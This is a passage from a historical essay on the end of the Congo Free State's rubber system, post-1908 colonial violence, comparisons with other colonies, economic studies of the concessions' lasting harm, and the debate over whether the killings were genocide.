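Harms argued in 1975, based on research on Abir's records, that the exhaustion of the rubber vines had broken the company's system by 1906, when serious debate about the Congo was just beginning in Europe. He also argued that attempts at reform had achieved little, whereas historians had usually credited British and Belgian reformers with ending the concession system.

The Abir company's rubber output collapsed in 1904, well before any law from Europe could have had much effect. The Commission of Inquiry published its findings in October 1905, the reform decrees followed in June 1906, and Belgium took over the Congo in November 1908.

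Abir gave up its business because it could no longer get enough rubber. Falling demand cannot explain the collapse, since rubber prices were still high in 1906 and rising.

As the vines ran out, agents demanded more time from fewer men, and villagers fought back, as the attacks on Abir's sentries in 1905 show. Harms himself writes that Abir lost control of its territory, which was a political failure as well as a botanical one. Roes attributes the end of rubber collection in such places to the exhaustion of the vines, the loss of people and desperate resistance. Each made the others worse, so it makes little sense to assign them separate shares.

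Harms takes other companies' production figures as a sign that the same thing happened in their territories. But Roes notes that forced collection continued after 1908 in the Kasai and along the Lomami river. The vine explanation is therefore strong for Abir but weaker for the country as a whole.

Coercion could continue even where the rubber vines were nearly gone. The Lomami company, which worked partly in the Aruwimi district, lost money from 1907 onwards, but its agents still sent armed men into villages to demand what rubber remained. A company with guns, a lease and no better business could keep using force for years after it stopped making a profit.

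### Witnesses, campaigners and annexation

The other account of how the system ended begins with the people who refused to collect rubber. Their resistance raised the cost of getting it and made the violence harder to hide. The state claimed to bring civilisation, but it had to burn villages to get its taxes, and missionaries lived near enough to see the smoke. In the Upper Congo, people called the state's representatives *Ipanga Ngunda*, "he who destroys the country".

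Africans also testified in large numbers to magistrates, missionaries and eventually the Commission of Inquiry. Roes, drawing on the historian Osumaka Likaka, argues that by testifying they played an important part in Leopold's defeat. Campaigners in Europe had few ways to check conditions in the forest, and they would have had much less to publish if Africans had not been willing to describe what sentries had done, often while those sentries still lived in their villages.

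The first organised complaints in Europe came from merchants whom the state had shut out of the rubber trade. Former officials, travellers and missionaries then added accounts of atrocities. The missionaries depended on the state's goodwill, so they had to weigh what a public protest would do to their work, and only some of them protested publicly.

Edmund Morel turned these complaints into a political movement. He worked for a Liverpool shipping company that carried the Congo's cargo, and noticed that the ships brought back rubber and ivory but took out mainly guns and ammunition. He reasoned that this could not be trade, because Africans were receiving so few goods in return. Morel blamed the state's seizure of the land, which had replaced voluntary exchange with force.

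After the Commons debate of May 1903, the British government sent its consul, Casement, up the river. An earlier consul, Pickersgill, had described forced labour in 1898, but he put most of the blame on the sentries and argued that nobody could build a peaceful state in central Africa without violence. His report did Leopold little harm. Casement's report, made public in February 1904, traced the sentries' violence back to the men who set the quotas.

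Morel, Casement and the missionary leader Henry Grattan Guinness founded the Congo Reform Association the following month, according to Lumen Learning's *Administration of the Belgian Congo*. The association published testimony and showed photographs of mutilated people at lantern lectures. Roes thinks these photographs were effective but gave a narrow view of the disaster, since hunger, rape and exhaustion were harder to photograph than a missing hand. He also criticises the reformers for presenting Leopold's rule as a perversion of colonialism, which let their audiences avoid questions about forced labour elsewhere.

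Leopold responded to the pressure by sending his own commissioners to investigate. They confirmed the main abuses and found that nothing restrained the administration's authority. His defenders could dismiss Casement as the agent of a rival empire, but the king had chosen these commissioners himself. The Spectator thought it inconceivable that Belgians could go on believing the earlier denials. The Congo, which had mostly been the king's affair, became a political issue in Belgium.

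Foreign pressure had unusual force because Leopold's claim to the Congo rested on recognition by other governments, whose approval he had won by promising a humanitarian mission. His lawyer, Sam Wiener, described the state in 1901 as an absolute monarchy limited only by the terms it had accepted in the Berlin Act. The governments that had recognised the state could threaten Leopold's position in ways that nobody inside it could.

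Belgium annexed the territory on 15 November 1908. Roes considers continued international pressure a significant reason for the decision, though he also cites work that emphasises Belgium's colonial lobby, which had grown more independent of the king. Annexation placed the colony under a parliament, and between 1908 and 1910 the new government began replacing the labour tax with a money tax.

Both accounts are partly right because they explain the end of different things. Abir stopped collecting rubber because the vines ran out and it lost control of the villages. The campaign ended Leopold's personal rule and removed the legal basis for taxing people in rubber. It is not clear that either would have been enough alone. Leopold would not accept lower revenue in 1906, so he would have had strong reason to continue if the vines had lasted. Without the campaign, the state could have used the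 same guns and tax to demand something else from the villages, as it already did with food and porterage.

### Aruwimi, 1908 to 1914

Morel wrote in 1919 that "no change whatsoever" had accompanied the Congo's transfer to Belgium. Van Oost and Henriet tested such claims in the Aruwimi district, which was about twice the size of Belgium and bordered Abir's old territory. They read the district commissioners' monthly reports, officials' personal files, and the letters that followed violent incidents.

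The Lomami company had 43 commercial agents there in 1908, while the state had fewer officials than that in the entire district. A decree of 1906 had forbidden private companies to arm their African guards, but in August 1908 the commissioner reported that the head of one trading post was constantly sending out workers with rifles and kept twice the permitted number of bullets. Around the same time, a village guard explained that his people could not deliver their tax in cassava bread because the company's men had taken all the women away to work.

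The state did act against some of these agents. It withdrew permits for armed escorts, took away one man's right to carry weapons, and arrested five agents in 1912 after complaints from British consuls. It also stationed more officials in the company's territory. In his report for 1912, the district commissioner called the company a state within a state and complained that its agents cared little about the population's well-being.

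Officials used similar violence themselves. In April 1910 the district commissioner, Lund, sent a hundred soldiers against five villages that he suspected of plotting against the nearby post of Lokilo. One officer later recalled an order to kill "as many natives as you can". The soldiers killed 167 men, women and children. Three days after the operation ended, King Albert, Leopold's successor, told an audience near Brussels that Belgium no longer colonised as people had in the past.

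Lund told his officers to leave the improper parts out of their reports. Officials in Boma and Brussels noticed the inconsistencies, and a state inspector questioned the soldiers. Another operation in the district that year killed 258 people. The minister of colonies was just as disturbed by it and called it a manhunt. But the state prosecuted neither Lund nor his officers after they reached Europe, possibly because a trial would have caused a scandal.

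Rules from 1906 required officials to try a show of force, called a police operation, before launching a military one. One of the main criticisms of Lund was that he had skipped this step. He defended the massacre to the minister, saying it had been conducted correctly and that there had been no other way to do it. Van Oost and Henriet conclude that the new rules gave officials a procedure for justifying violence, and that the main change after 1908 was how much they had to explain it.

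The last of their cases concerns Joseph Dandoy, an official who forced a girl of about twelve to live with him by threatening to arrest her father. Others accused him of abusing soldiers' wives. The courts acquitted him in the girl's case, but the government removed him in 1914 because his conduct was damaging relations with chiefs and soldiers. It recorded that he had left because of illness. The government cared more about order than Leopold's administration had, but not much more about the victims.

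These cases come from files that officials kept because something had gone wrong. They are good evidence that such violence continued and that senior officials now investigated some of it, but not of whether it became more or less common. Van Oost and Henriet suggest that rubber collection may even have become harsher in the first Belgian years, since men had to go deeper into the forest for the remaining rubber. People who worked for the Lomami company used the term *wando wo limolo* for the weight a person lost because of the tax.

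The state abolished the rubber tax zone by zone, and the last parts of Aruwimi paid it until 1912. The district's yearly rubber tax fell from about 184 tonnes in 1907 to less than 13 in 1911, partly because fewer places still owed it and partly because the vines were nearly gone. Plantation rubber was also driving wild rubber off the market, so the reform cost the new government much less than it would have cost Leopold ten years earlier. The Lomami company moved into plantations and mining, where it used other kinds of forced labour.

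## Which cause comparisons with other colonies and districts point to

Rubber collection in Aruwimi stayed violent after Leopold lost the Congo, so his character cannot be the whole explanation. Writers have also blamed the world rubber boom, forced labour and the private concession companies. Because the Congo Free State had all of these at once, its history alone is a poor guide to which mattered most. Comparisons with places that shared in the boom but lacked some of the other factors suggest that the violence was worst where villagers had to hand over rubber to armed men who profited from it and had little to fear from the courts.

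| Place | Leopold in charge | Forced collection | Monopoly company | Extreme violence over rubber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abir and Anversoise concessions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crown Domain | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Aruwimi, 1908–12 | No | Yes | In part of it | Yes |
| Mpoko concession, French Congo | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Putumayo, western Amazon | No | Yes | In practice | Yes |
| Gold Coast | No | Little | No | Little sign of it |
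| French Guinea | No | Little | No | Little sign of it |
| Benin, Nigeria | No | Little | No | Little sign of it |

In these eight places, extreme violence accompanied forced collection, regardless of who ruled or whether a company held a monopoly. The comparison is crude. Scandals drew investigators to the Congo and the Putumayo, so similar violence elsewhere may have left fewer records.

### The same boom under other governments

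*Rubber will not keep in this country* (Fenske 2011), a study of the Benin region of Nigeria, lists Africa's largest exporters of wild rubber as Angola, the Congo Free State, the French Congo, French Guinea and the Gold Coast. High prices gave governments and traders in all five a reason to seek more rubber, but their methods differed.

On the Gold Coast, a British colony in what is now Ghana, Africans tapped and sold rubber. *The Legacy of Rubber* (Mateu-Romero, 2026), a statistical study of the Congo's rubber posts, cites the historian Raymond Dumett's finding that they saved some of the profits and later invested them in cocoa farms. A man at Bongandanga, in the Congo, had nothing to invest because he received only a string of beads for a fortnight's rubber.

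In French Guinea, local collectors and Muslim traders dominated the rubber business until 1901 and sent the rubber to the port of Freetown, in the neighbouring British colony of Sierra Leone. European merchant houses then entered the long-distance trade, and the colonial government helped them redirect it to Conakry, the colony's own port. The French used state power to win trade from a rival port, whereas Leopold's decrees had replaced trade with a tax. This difference mattered greatly to collectors, because those who could choose between buyers could avoid one who beat them.

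Benin helps test another common explanation, that the Congo was violent because its government was too weak to control its agents. Britain conquered Benin in 1897, partly for its rubber. Gangs of Yoruba and Fante tappers from outside the region moved in and stripped the forests, and a British official later wrote that he could count the dead trees by the hundred. The government required outsiders to buy a ten-shilling licence every six months and promised chiefs half the fines from convictions, but it had too few guards to enforce the rules.

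Benin had high prices, a weak state and ruined forests, but its tappers worked for their own profit. Its government lacked the means to stop people collecting rubber, while Leopold's state used what force it had to make people collect it. British rule in Benin was violent in other ways. It began with the sack of the city and a war against chiefs who resisted. Fenske warns that colonial officials tended to leave problems they had caused out of the records.

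### The system without the king

The French Congo, across the river from Leopold's state, copied his concession system. Most of the French colony's concession companies failed to make a profit, which Mateu-Romero attributes to scarcer rubber, fewer people and higher transport costs. The Mpoko company, near Bangui, was an exception. The historian Daniel Vangroenweghe found in *The 'Leopold II' concession system exported to French Congo* (2006) that Mpoko resembled Leopold's companies far more than historians had thought. Roes cites this work as evidence that the Free State's brutal way of collecting rubber spread abroad.

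The French Republic governed the territory where the Mpoko company operated, so the system could evidently work without Leopold. But Mpoko took its methods from the Congo Free State. Belgians held about half the shares. Its director in Africa, a Norwegian named Schiötz, came from Leopold's Crown Domain, as did his first European agents and his first thirty African employees. The case shows that experienced men could take the methods to another colony, but not that the French would have developed them on their own.

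The Putumayo, a rubber district in the western Amazon, is a more independent test. Casement investigated it in 1910 and, as Roes notes, wrote a report similar to his earlier one on the Congo. The Peruvian Amazon Company, which was registered in London, forced indigenous people to gather rubber and paid its station managers a commission. It held people through debts it said they owed, whereas Leopold's state had used a tax. Very similar abuses therefore developed on another continent without a European king or a colonial rubber tax.

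### Rubber without companies, and cotton

The violence did not require private companies either. In the Crown Domain, state officers and their soldiers collected the rubber, and refugees described killings as bad as any on Abir's land. Wolf and Wolf, in a 1936 history of rubber that Mateu-Romero quotes, wrote that the government took its rubber taxes just as the companies did. In both cases, the local man in charge decided how much to demand. The companies may still have worsened the violence, because the state supervised them poorly.

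Forced labour is a stronger candidate, since all the most violent cases involved it, but it does not always lead to killing on this scale. In later decades the Belgian colonial government forced Congolese villagers to grow cotton. Roes judges that this system was just as coercive as the rubber tax but did not produce the same culture of violence.

The crop may be part of the reason. An official can see whether a farmer has planted and weeded a cotton field, and the farmer can grow cotton again every year without walking further to find it. Rubber collectors worked out of sight in the forest and had to walk further each season as they used up the rubber nearby, so agents relied on sentries and hostages.

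However, the cotton years differed from the rubber years in more than the crop. By then the Belgian administration had extended its control over the country and gradually curbed the worst physical abuse, and its officials had experience of governing that Leopold's young recruits had lacked. The comparison shows that compulsion alone does not explain the killing, but it does not show how much of the difference was due to the crop and how much to a stronger government.

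### Both sides of a concession border

Two economic studies measure the rubber system's lasting harm to development in today's Congo. They don't directly measure how many people died. A district could have lost half its people and later recovered, or lost few and stayed poor.

Lowes and Montero compare people who live just inside the old Abir and Anversoise concessions with people just outside. Leopold ruled both groups' ancestors, and the world price of rubber was the same for both, so neither his character nor the boom can by itself explain a difference between them. The borders followed the edges of river basins that Europeans had barely explored, which means that officials are unlikely to have drawn them around villages that were already poorer. The study uses household health surveys from 2007 and 2014 and estimates, in simplified form:

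outcome = α + γ × inside + f(distance to the border) + controls + error

The variable "inside" is 1 for a village within an old concession and 0 for one outside. The function f allows schooling or wealth to change gradually with distance from the border on either side, and the controls include age and sex. The coefficient γ measures the jump at the border that remains after accounting for these.

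This jump measures the effect of the concessions only if everything else that matters for development changed smoothly across the border before 1892, and villages could not choose which side of it they were on. The second assumption is easy to accept, because no village had a say in the contracts.

Lowes and Montero divided the area into squares and looked for jumps at the concession border in rainfall, altitude, soil, malaria, tsetse flies and earlier exposure to the slave trade. They found none. There is less evidence on African societies before the concessions than on geography. Population densities are available for only 329 of the 894 squares near the border.

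| Outcome today | Gap close to the border | Gap within 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| Share of people who can read | −19 percentage points | −15 percentage points |
| Wealth score (logarithm) | −0.35 | −0.26 |
| Women's height for age | −11 percentile points | −9 percentile points |
| Children's height for age | −9 percentile points | −9 percentile points |

People within 100 kilometres of the border average about five years of schooling, so a gap of 1.4 years is large. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.6 years. Lowes and Montero report the wealth gap as 26 per cent, but they treat the difference in logarithms as a percentage, and the exact conversion gives about 23 per cent.

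Lowes and Montero ran the same test on the Congo's other major river basins, because the edge of a basin might mark a difference in wealth even without a rubber company. The gaps at the concession borders were larger than those at most of the other basins. Outcomes were also worse around posts that had opened earlier or collected more rubber. Migration is harder to rule out because nobody recorded who fled during the rubber years. If the most able people escaped across the border and stayed there, their descendants would raise the outcomes measured outside the concessions. By the study's calculations, a great many people would have had to do this to explain the whole gap.

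The researchers surveyed 520 people in Gemena in 2015 to find out how fourteen years of rubber collection could matter a century later. Colonial officials founded the town near the border of the Anversoise concession in the 1920s, and most families had come from surrounding villages. Villages inside the old concession were 35 percentage points less likely to elect their chief than villages outside it, and more likely to have a hereditary one. Their chiefs also took less responsibility for things like roads, schools and settling disputes. This fits the history, since the companies had removed chiefs who would not cooperate and the colonial state had often recognised particular families as rulers.

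The survey's other main result was that people with roots inside the concession trusted others more, felt closer to them and were more in favour of sharing income. Lowes and Montero had expected the violence to leave people less trusting. They suggest that villagers came to rely on one another when their chiefs could no longer protect them. For example, men of the same age made pacts to help one another on the long searches for rubber.

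An experiment only partly supports this. One player earned money by tapping dots on a screen, and another decided how much of it to take. People from the old concession took about five percentage points more than people from outside it. The researchers interpret this as support for sharing, but it could also show a readiness to take a stranger's earnings. When players could give away their own money, the two groups did not differ.

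Migrants from the old concession had less education and income than other migrants to Gemena, but the gap had closed among their children and later descendants. The more trusting attitudes persisted. The disadvantage therefore seems to come from the villages and how they are run, and families can escape it by moving.

The border comparison is good evidence that heavier exposure to the rubber system did lasting damage. It cannot show which part of the system was responsible, because villages inside the border were subject to the company, the quota, the sentries and a degraded chief all at once. Villages outside the border also suffered forced labour and violence, so the difference between the two sides understates the harm relative to having no such system.

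### Where the posts stood

Mateu-Romero covers the whole country, using a 1907 map that shows 322 colonial posts. No detailed record survives of how much rubber each district produced, so Mateu-Romero uses recorded sightings of the main rubber vine, *Landolphia owariensis*, along with rainfall and temperature, to score each place from 0 to 1 on how likely the vine was to grow there.

The odds of finding a post were about 2.8 times as high in a place that scored 0.8 as in one that scored 0.2. In the underlying model, each additional point on the scale adds 1.744 to the log odds, so a difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds by e^1.05. The data are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds to odds nearly ten times as high. Posts were also more common where more people had lived in 1880, as expected, since the business needed labour as well as vines.

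By 1928, after the rubber tax had ended, the presence of rubber vines no longer predicted where posts stood. The posts that had closed since 1907 were mostly in places rich in rubber. The state had apparently opened these posts for the rubber and closed them when it no longer needed them.

To measure lasting harm, Mateu-Romero uses satellite images of lights at night, a rough guide to electricity and economic activity. Places near old posts are slightly brighter than others, which would suggest that the posts did some good. But officials built posts on rivers and trade routes, where towns might have grown anyway. The study therefore uses the vine as what economists call an instrument, something that influenced where posts went but, by assumption, affects today's lights in no other way. The effect of a post is then:

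effect of a post = change in light with rubber ÷ change in the chance of a post with rubber

Moving from the bottom to the top of the rubber scale lowers light by 0.154 in the Congo. If the same move raised the chance of a post by, for example, 25 percentage points, the effect of a post would be −0.154 divided by 0.25, or about −0.6.

| What the estimate holds constant | Simple estimate | Instrumented estimate | 95 per cent range | Strength of instrument (F) |
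|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic group | +0.010 | −0.44 | −0.90 to 0.01 | 12.5 |
| Concession | +0.008 | −0.46 | −0.84 to −0.08 | 29.7 |
| Each combination of the two | +0.010 | −0.61 | −1.42 to 0.21 | 6.0 |

The simple and instrumented estimates have opposite signs, and the instrumented ones are about fifty times larger. The ranges in the table allow for places within 50 kilometres of each other tending to be alike. The strictest version is too imprecise to establish harm by itself, since its range includes zero and its F value is below 10, the usual minimum for trusting an instrument.

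The negative estimates may also exaggerate the effect of each post. Men walked for days to find vines, so the rubber tax could ruin villages far from any post, and the calculation would attribute all of that damage to the posts. This would not weaken the case that rubber collection did lasting harm, since the harm would still come from the same system.

In the countries bordering the Congo, there was almost no relationship between how well the climate suited the vine and how bright a place was, and in former British colonies the places that suited it were brighter. If this climate were itself bad for development, those places should have been darker, as in the Congo. The damage apparently came from the way the Congo's rulers exploited the rubber, not from the forest or the vine.

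Later governments could distort the comparison with other countries, because they may have neglected the Congo's rubber forests more than other countries neglected theirs. Lowes and Montero note that under Mobutu, who ruled from 1965 to 1997, the Equateur region received only 1.5 per cent of the government's budget. Their own study compares villages a few kilometres apart, which probably suffered much the same neglect, so this problem affects it less.

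### Leopold or the system

Roes argues that historians have paid too much attention to King Leopold. After Leopold died in 1909, Belgium's colonial lobby made him a national hero known for his energy and vision, while the reformers' picture of him as a villain survived abroad. The state's archives stayed closed until the 1980s. Vangroenweghe and another historian, Jules Marchal, then used them to write damning accounts of the regime. In Roes's view, these accounts condemned Leopold but still focused mainly on him.

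Roes argues that this focus is too narrow. It limits the violence to the rubber districts between 1890 and 1908, although military columns plundered other regions and the demand for porters fell hardest on the lower Congo. It also treats the violence as planned in Europe, when many of the methods came from Africa. Slave and ivory traders in the east had already developed ways of extracting goods by terror, and the state's officials copied them, probably with the help of Zanzibari intermediaries. Ardent imperialists in Britain, Germany and France also had ambitions similar to Leopold's.

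Roes proposes seven partial causes instead: the conquest itself, economic exploitation, a shortage of money, African resistance, conflicts and alliances among African societies, the motives of individual perpetrators, and racism. These describe the Congo better than one man's greed does. But Roes does not say how much each mattered, and several also existed in places with far less violence over rubber. Benin, for instance, had a recent conquest, armed resistance and a government short of staff. Roes calls the list a starting point and wants historians to work out how the causes combined in each district.

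Relations with African rulers are one likely cause of these local differences. Lowes and Montero report that peoples with more centralised governments, as in the south, were better able to resist the companies. The northern concessions lay among small communities without a central ruler who could bargain or fight on their behalf.

In a footnote, Roes maintains that nobody planned the mass violence centrally, but acknowledges that senior officials, such as district commissioners or the deputy governor-general, sometimes ordered extreme violence themselves.

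Similar systems arose without Leopold at Mpoko and in the Putumayo, but in the Congo he set the system up and kept it going. His decrees shut out the rival buyers who gave collectors elsewhere some choice, and he kept demanding revenue through every attempt at reform. Officials and trading firms in French West Africa blocked attempts to bring in concession companies, according to Mateu-Romero, but nobody inside the Congo Free State could overrule the king.

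## Whether the killing was indifferent, racist or genocidal

The worst violence over rubber happened where armed men forced villagers to collect it, whoever ruled the territory. The killers evidently wanted rubber, but that does not show what they thought of the villagers. A man may shoot people because he is indifferent to their deaths, because he despises them, or because he wants to be rid of their whole people. The shooting would look the same in each case, so historians have to infer the motive from what officials wrote, whom they killed and when they stopped.

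### Violence that followed the rubber

The violence mostly depended on whether villages delivered enough rubber. Officials who wanted Africans dead for its own sake would have had little reason to spare villages that met their rubber tax. De Roo (2020) writes in *Koloniaal Congo* that violence came when a village produced too little rubber, and that the terror was meant to break resistance and warn others. He adds that with so few soldiers, force or the threat of it was often the only way to make a whole population deliver. When the rubber ran out, the state closed many of its posts in the rubber districts, though people still lived there.

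Historians have found no plan to exterminate the Congolese. Roes considers this one of the objections to placing the Congo in a history of genocide that deserve consideration. The lack of a documented plan is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because Leopold's government burned most of its remaining papers in 1908. But Roes thinks the king's men were probably trying to hide his finances, not the harm to the Congolese. In some surviving reports, officials boasted of extreme violence. If Roes is right, the people who chose what to burn worried more about the accounts than about the killings, which fits indifference better than a secret plan.

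The regime also needed workers. Leopold reportedly called the cutting off of hands idiotic, because hands were "the one thing I need in the Congo". The remark is second-hand and suspiciously neat, but if he did make it, he was objecting only to the loss of labour. He also invited experts from the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine to help fight disease, partly to preserve the workforce and partly to quiet his British critics. Neither motive required sympathy for the patients, but he would not have invited the experts if he had wanted the patients dead.

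Roes notes that scholars have largely kept the term "colonial genocide" for places where Europeans settled. Settlers wanted land, and the people already living on it were often in their way. Leopold's forests were worth nothing to him without people to collect the rubber, so his agents had a reason not to exterminate a district. They still killed people there, and shooting a few might frighten the rest into collecting rubber.

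### Terror as a choice

Indifference usually suggests neglect, but much of the violence was deliberate. According to Hochschild, the administration gave each station a manual that included advice on taking hostages to put pressure on chiefs. Brussels denied that its agents took hostages. The practice was therefore more than improvisation by isolated agents under pressure, and whoever wrote the advice had considered how a chief would feel and how to exploit that.

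Hochschild writes that when a village refused to collect rubber, troops sometimes shot everyone in sight as a warning to neighbouring villages. Reform campaigners published a junior officer's account of one such raid. He said his commander had ordered the soldiers to hang the dead men's heads on the village palisade and to arrange the women and children there in the form of a cross. The campaigners had an interest in printing the worst stories they could find, but such a display would have been pointless unless other people saw it.

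Some soldiers may have had a reason to kill that had nothing to do with rubber. E. V. Sjöblom, a Swedish missionary, told a public meeting in London in 1897 that a state officer paid soldiers in brass rods for baskets of hands. A soldier also told him that the commissioner had promised to shorten their service if they brought in plenty of hands. If this is accurate, those soldiers gained from each death whether or not it produced any rubber. Their superiors could have seen killing as a means to revenue while giving soldiers a reason to make it their goal. An officer who did not care how many people died might easily set up such a reward, and the resulting killings would look much as if hatred had motivated them.

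Someone who never asks whether his business is killing people is careless, but if he learns that it is and carries on, he has made a decision about them. Leopold knew about mass killing by early 1900 at the latest and kept the quotas. His biographer Barbara Emerson thought that he wanted money and "chose not to interest himself" once the abuses were out of hand. That describes his habits well, but it is too generous for his last years in charge, when his own commission reported the facts to him and he insisted on keeping the revenue.

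### What Jacques threatened

Roes cites a letter by Jules Jacques as an extreme example of how officials responded to resistance. Jacques wanted the people of Inongo beaten into "absolute submission or complete extinction" for cutting rubber vines, and threatened to kill them all if they cut one more.

Jacques wanted obedience. His threat was conditional, and the people of Inongo could apparently have lived if they had heeded the warning and left the vines alone. Lothar von Trotha, the German commander in South West Africa, gave the Herero no such choice in October 1904. He announced that his troops would shoot any Herero found within the colony, armed or not, and the Herero could not have stayed there alive whatever they did for the Germans.

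In making the threat, he treated either submission or extinction as an acceptable outcome. Submission would have brought him rubber, while extinction would have brought none from these people but would have protected the vines and frightened others. He did not suggest that the death of everyone in Inongo would be a loss, even of labour.

A threat can be dangerous and sincerely meant even if it is conditional. A kidnapper who will kill his hostage unless the family pays intends to kill if they refuse. Jacques threatened to destroy a whole community, including children and people who had never touched a vine, if anyone cut another vine. If he had carried out the threat, he would have intended to destroy that community, whatever his reason. He may have been bluffing, and we can't tell from the letter alone. But some expeditions came close to what he described. The Ndekere, a people in the north,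 remember the state's 1901 expeditions against them as a massacre that nearly exterminated them.

Roes translates Jacques's insult, *une bien vilaine engeance*, as "filthy scum", but something like "a thoroughly nasty breed" would be closer to the French. Jacques was annoyed about particular vines but blamed a kind of people, which may have made the threat easier to write.

### Contempt and the weight of a life

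Much of the racism in the Congo was a belief among officials and agents that Africans mattered less than Europeans, rather than a wish to see them dead. One way to separate these attitudes is to ask how much rubber an official would have given up to prevent one death. An official who hated Africans would have given up rubber to cause the death, and a completely indifferent one would have given up nothing to prevent it. A contemptuous official might have given up 5 kilograms to save a villager and 1,000 to save a Belgian clerk.

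If saving a life meant losing 100 kilograms of rubber, that official would save the clerk and let the villager die, just as he would if he placed no value on the villager's life. The same is true whenever he values the rubber at stake more than the villager's life. An official could therefore sincerely regret African deaths, support laws against cruelty and still run a system that killed people year after year.

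The doctrine of the "lazy native" helped to keep the value low. Many Africans would not collect rubber on the terms Europeans offered. Europeans put this down to laziness and concluded that forced labour would teach them to work. The state could then describe the labour tax as a benefit to those who paid it. When people fled the tax, this seemed to confirm that they were lazy and needed more forced labour.

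Low pay explains villagers' reluctance to gather rubber more simply than laziness does. In 1897 Abir paid them about a quarter of a franc per kilogram, and at Baringa a kilogram later took some 20 hours to gather, so a collector earned little more than a centime an hour. He could feed his family better by farming and fishing. On the Gold Coast, where Africans could sell rubber and keep a worthwhile share of the money, they tapped it without sentries to force them. De Roo writes that Europeans saw the Congolese as work-shy toddlers who would not listen and had to feel the firm hand of the "civilised" white man. That belief is insulting, but it suggests an intention to use the Congolese as workers rather than to destroy them.

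Social Darwinism held that races compete for survival as species do, and that the stronger rightly dominate the weaker. Roes writes that the imperial elite thought such domination was vital to the strength of the Belgian "race", though historians still poorly understand how much the idea influenced the elite's actions. Believers could accept African deaths as natural or welcome them as a victory. In the Congo, the idea mostly justified ruling Africans. About 3,000 Europeans lived there in 1900, far too few to replace the people they governed.

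Indifference to African lives cannot explain some of the cruelty. In the 1890s the Belgian magistrate Stanislas Lefranc saw some thirty children waiting to be flogged in Léopoldville, several of them only seven or eight years old. They had supposedly laughed in the presence of a white man, and each received 25 lashes. Someone indifferent to the children would have had no reason to punish them for laughing. The whipping enforced deference to white people, which mattered to the Europeans even when no rubber was at stake. Lefranc's superiors mocked his protests, and the pamphlets and articles he published in Belgium drew little reaction.

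Contempt can make people indifferent to a death and also make them want to humiliate the living. It is harder to say whether the contempt came before the brutality. Officials arrived believing that Africans were inferior, as many people across Europe did, and this made brutal methods easier to adopt. But men who made their living from forced labour also had a reason to believe that the people they forced to work deserved it, and each year of whipping made it seem more normal.

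Jules Marchal, a Belgian official who went to the Congo in 1948 and became a district commissioner, had villagers flogged for missing cotton quotas or leaving grass around their huts. He later became one of the regime's most important critics. In *Early Whistle-blowers on Belgian Colonialism*, Breman recalls Marchal telling him that he had felt no qualms, because exploiting people in this way was normal practice. After independence in 1960, Marchal stayed on as an adviser without the power to punish anyone, and he and Congolese people began visiting one another's homes. He said this taught him to see black people through the eyes of "a human being" as well as those of a colonialist. He had known Africans for twelve years by then, so he had hardly lacked information about them before his position changed.

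Marchal was one man remembering a later period, but his account suggests that the job itself produced some of the contempt. That would explain why replacing officials made so little difference. It also fits Roes's report that in the east, Muslim *Waungwana*, who had adopted the culture of the coast, looked down on the pagan *Washenzi*, which made it easier to brutalise them. Because religion marked the difference between the two groups, a few *Washenzi* could escape by converting, but Africans under Leopold had no such way to escape contempt for their race.

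The victims' lack of power also mattered. When Lothaire hanged an Irish trader in 1895, the execution caused a diplomatic crisis and drew public attention to the Congo, whereas thousands of African deaths had not. Race is an obvious reason, but Britain could also hold Leopold to account for killing a British subject, while a villager in the forest had no government to complain on his behalf. Racism led officials to value the villager's life less, and they were seldom punished for acting on that prejudice because he lacked power.

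### What the Genocide Convention requires

The United Nations adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948, long after Leopold's death, so the question is whether its definition fits what happened and not whether a court could have convicted him. The Convention defines genocide as certain acts committed with the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, as such, in whole or in part. The acts are:

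- killing members of the group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- deliberately imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically
- imposing measures to prevent births
- forcibly transferring its children to another group.

Several of the acts listed in the legal definition of genocide happened in the Congo. Soldiers killed and maimed people, and the state sent children to mission schools. But the definition also requires special intent, the aim of destroying the group. The state took the children because it wanted workers and soldiers. Hunger and falling birth rates did enormous damage to some peoples, but there is little sign that officials imposed them to destroy those peoples.

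Perpetrators rarely write down genocidal intent, so courts can infer it from a pattern of conduct. In Croatia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that such intent must be the only reasonable conclusion from the pattern. For the Congo Free State as a whole, another reasonable conclusion is that officials used terror to get rubber.

Special intent does not require hatred. In 2001 the appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of Goran Jelisić, that a person can commit genocide for a personal motive such as money. A company that killed a whole people to take over their forest would be guilty of genocide even if its directors did not hate the victims. A profit motive therefore does not rule out genocide in the Congo, but Leopold's profit depended on keeping many of the victims alive and at work, which counts against a finding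 of genocide.

This argument is stronger for the state's general policy than for individual officers. An officer who decided to wipe out a rebellious people could have had genocidal intent even if Brussels wanted those people to collect rubber. Jacques's threat and the Ndekere's memory of 1901 make this a real possibility. To prove it, historians would need to know, for each expedition, what the officers ordered, whom they spared and whether the victims made up a substantial part of an ethnic group. A finding about one expedition would not settle the question for the whole country.

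### The argument over the word

*The Crime of the Congo* dates the present debate to 1998, when Hochschild wrote that the killing was of genocidal proportions but not, strictly speaking, genocide. When a Japanese newspaper put the word "genocide" in the title of one of his articles in 2005, he called the title misleading and said nobody had asked him. The Congolese political scientist Georges Nzongola-Ntalaja also found no policy of extermination, though he thought the death toll large enough to speak of a "Congo holocaust".

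The historian Robert Weisbord argued in 2003 that the Congo Free State committed genocide, because genocide requires only an attempt to eliminate part of a people. He is right about the definition, but killing some members of a group to make the others work is different from trying to eliminate that part of the group. His argument is most convincing where soldiers destroyed whole communities as an example to others, because there they intended the destruction itself.

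Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who invented the word genocide, called the Congo case "an unambiguous genocide" in an unpublished manuscript from the 1950s, but he blamed the savagery of African soldiers. Those soldiers worked for a state that armed them, sent them out and sometimes counted the severed hands they brought back. Roes notes that Europeans during the Free State period commonly blamed the "savage instincts" of African troops, so Lemkin was repeating one of the regime's racist excuses while condemning what it had done.

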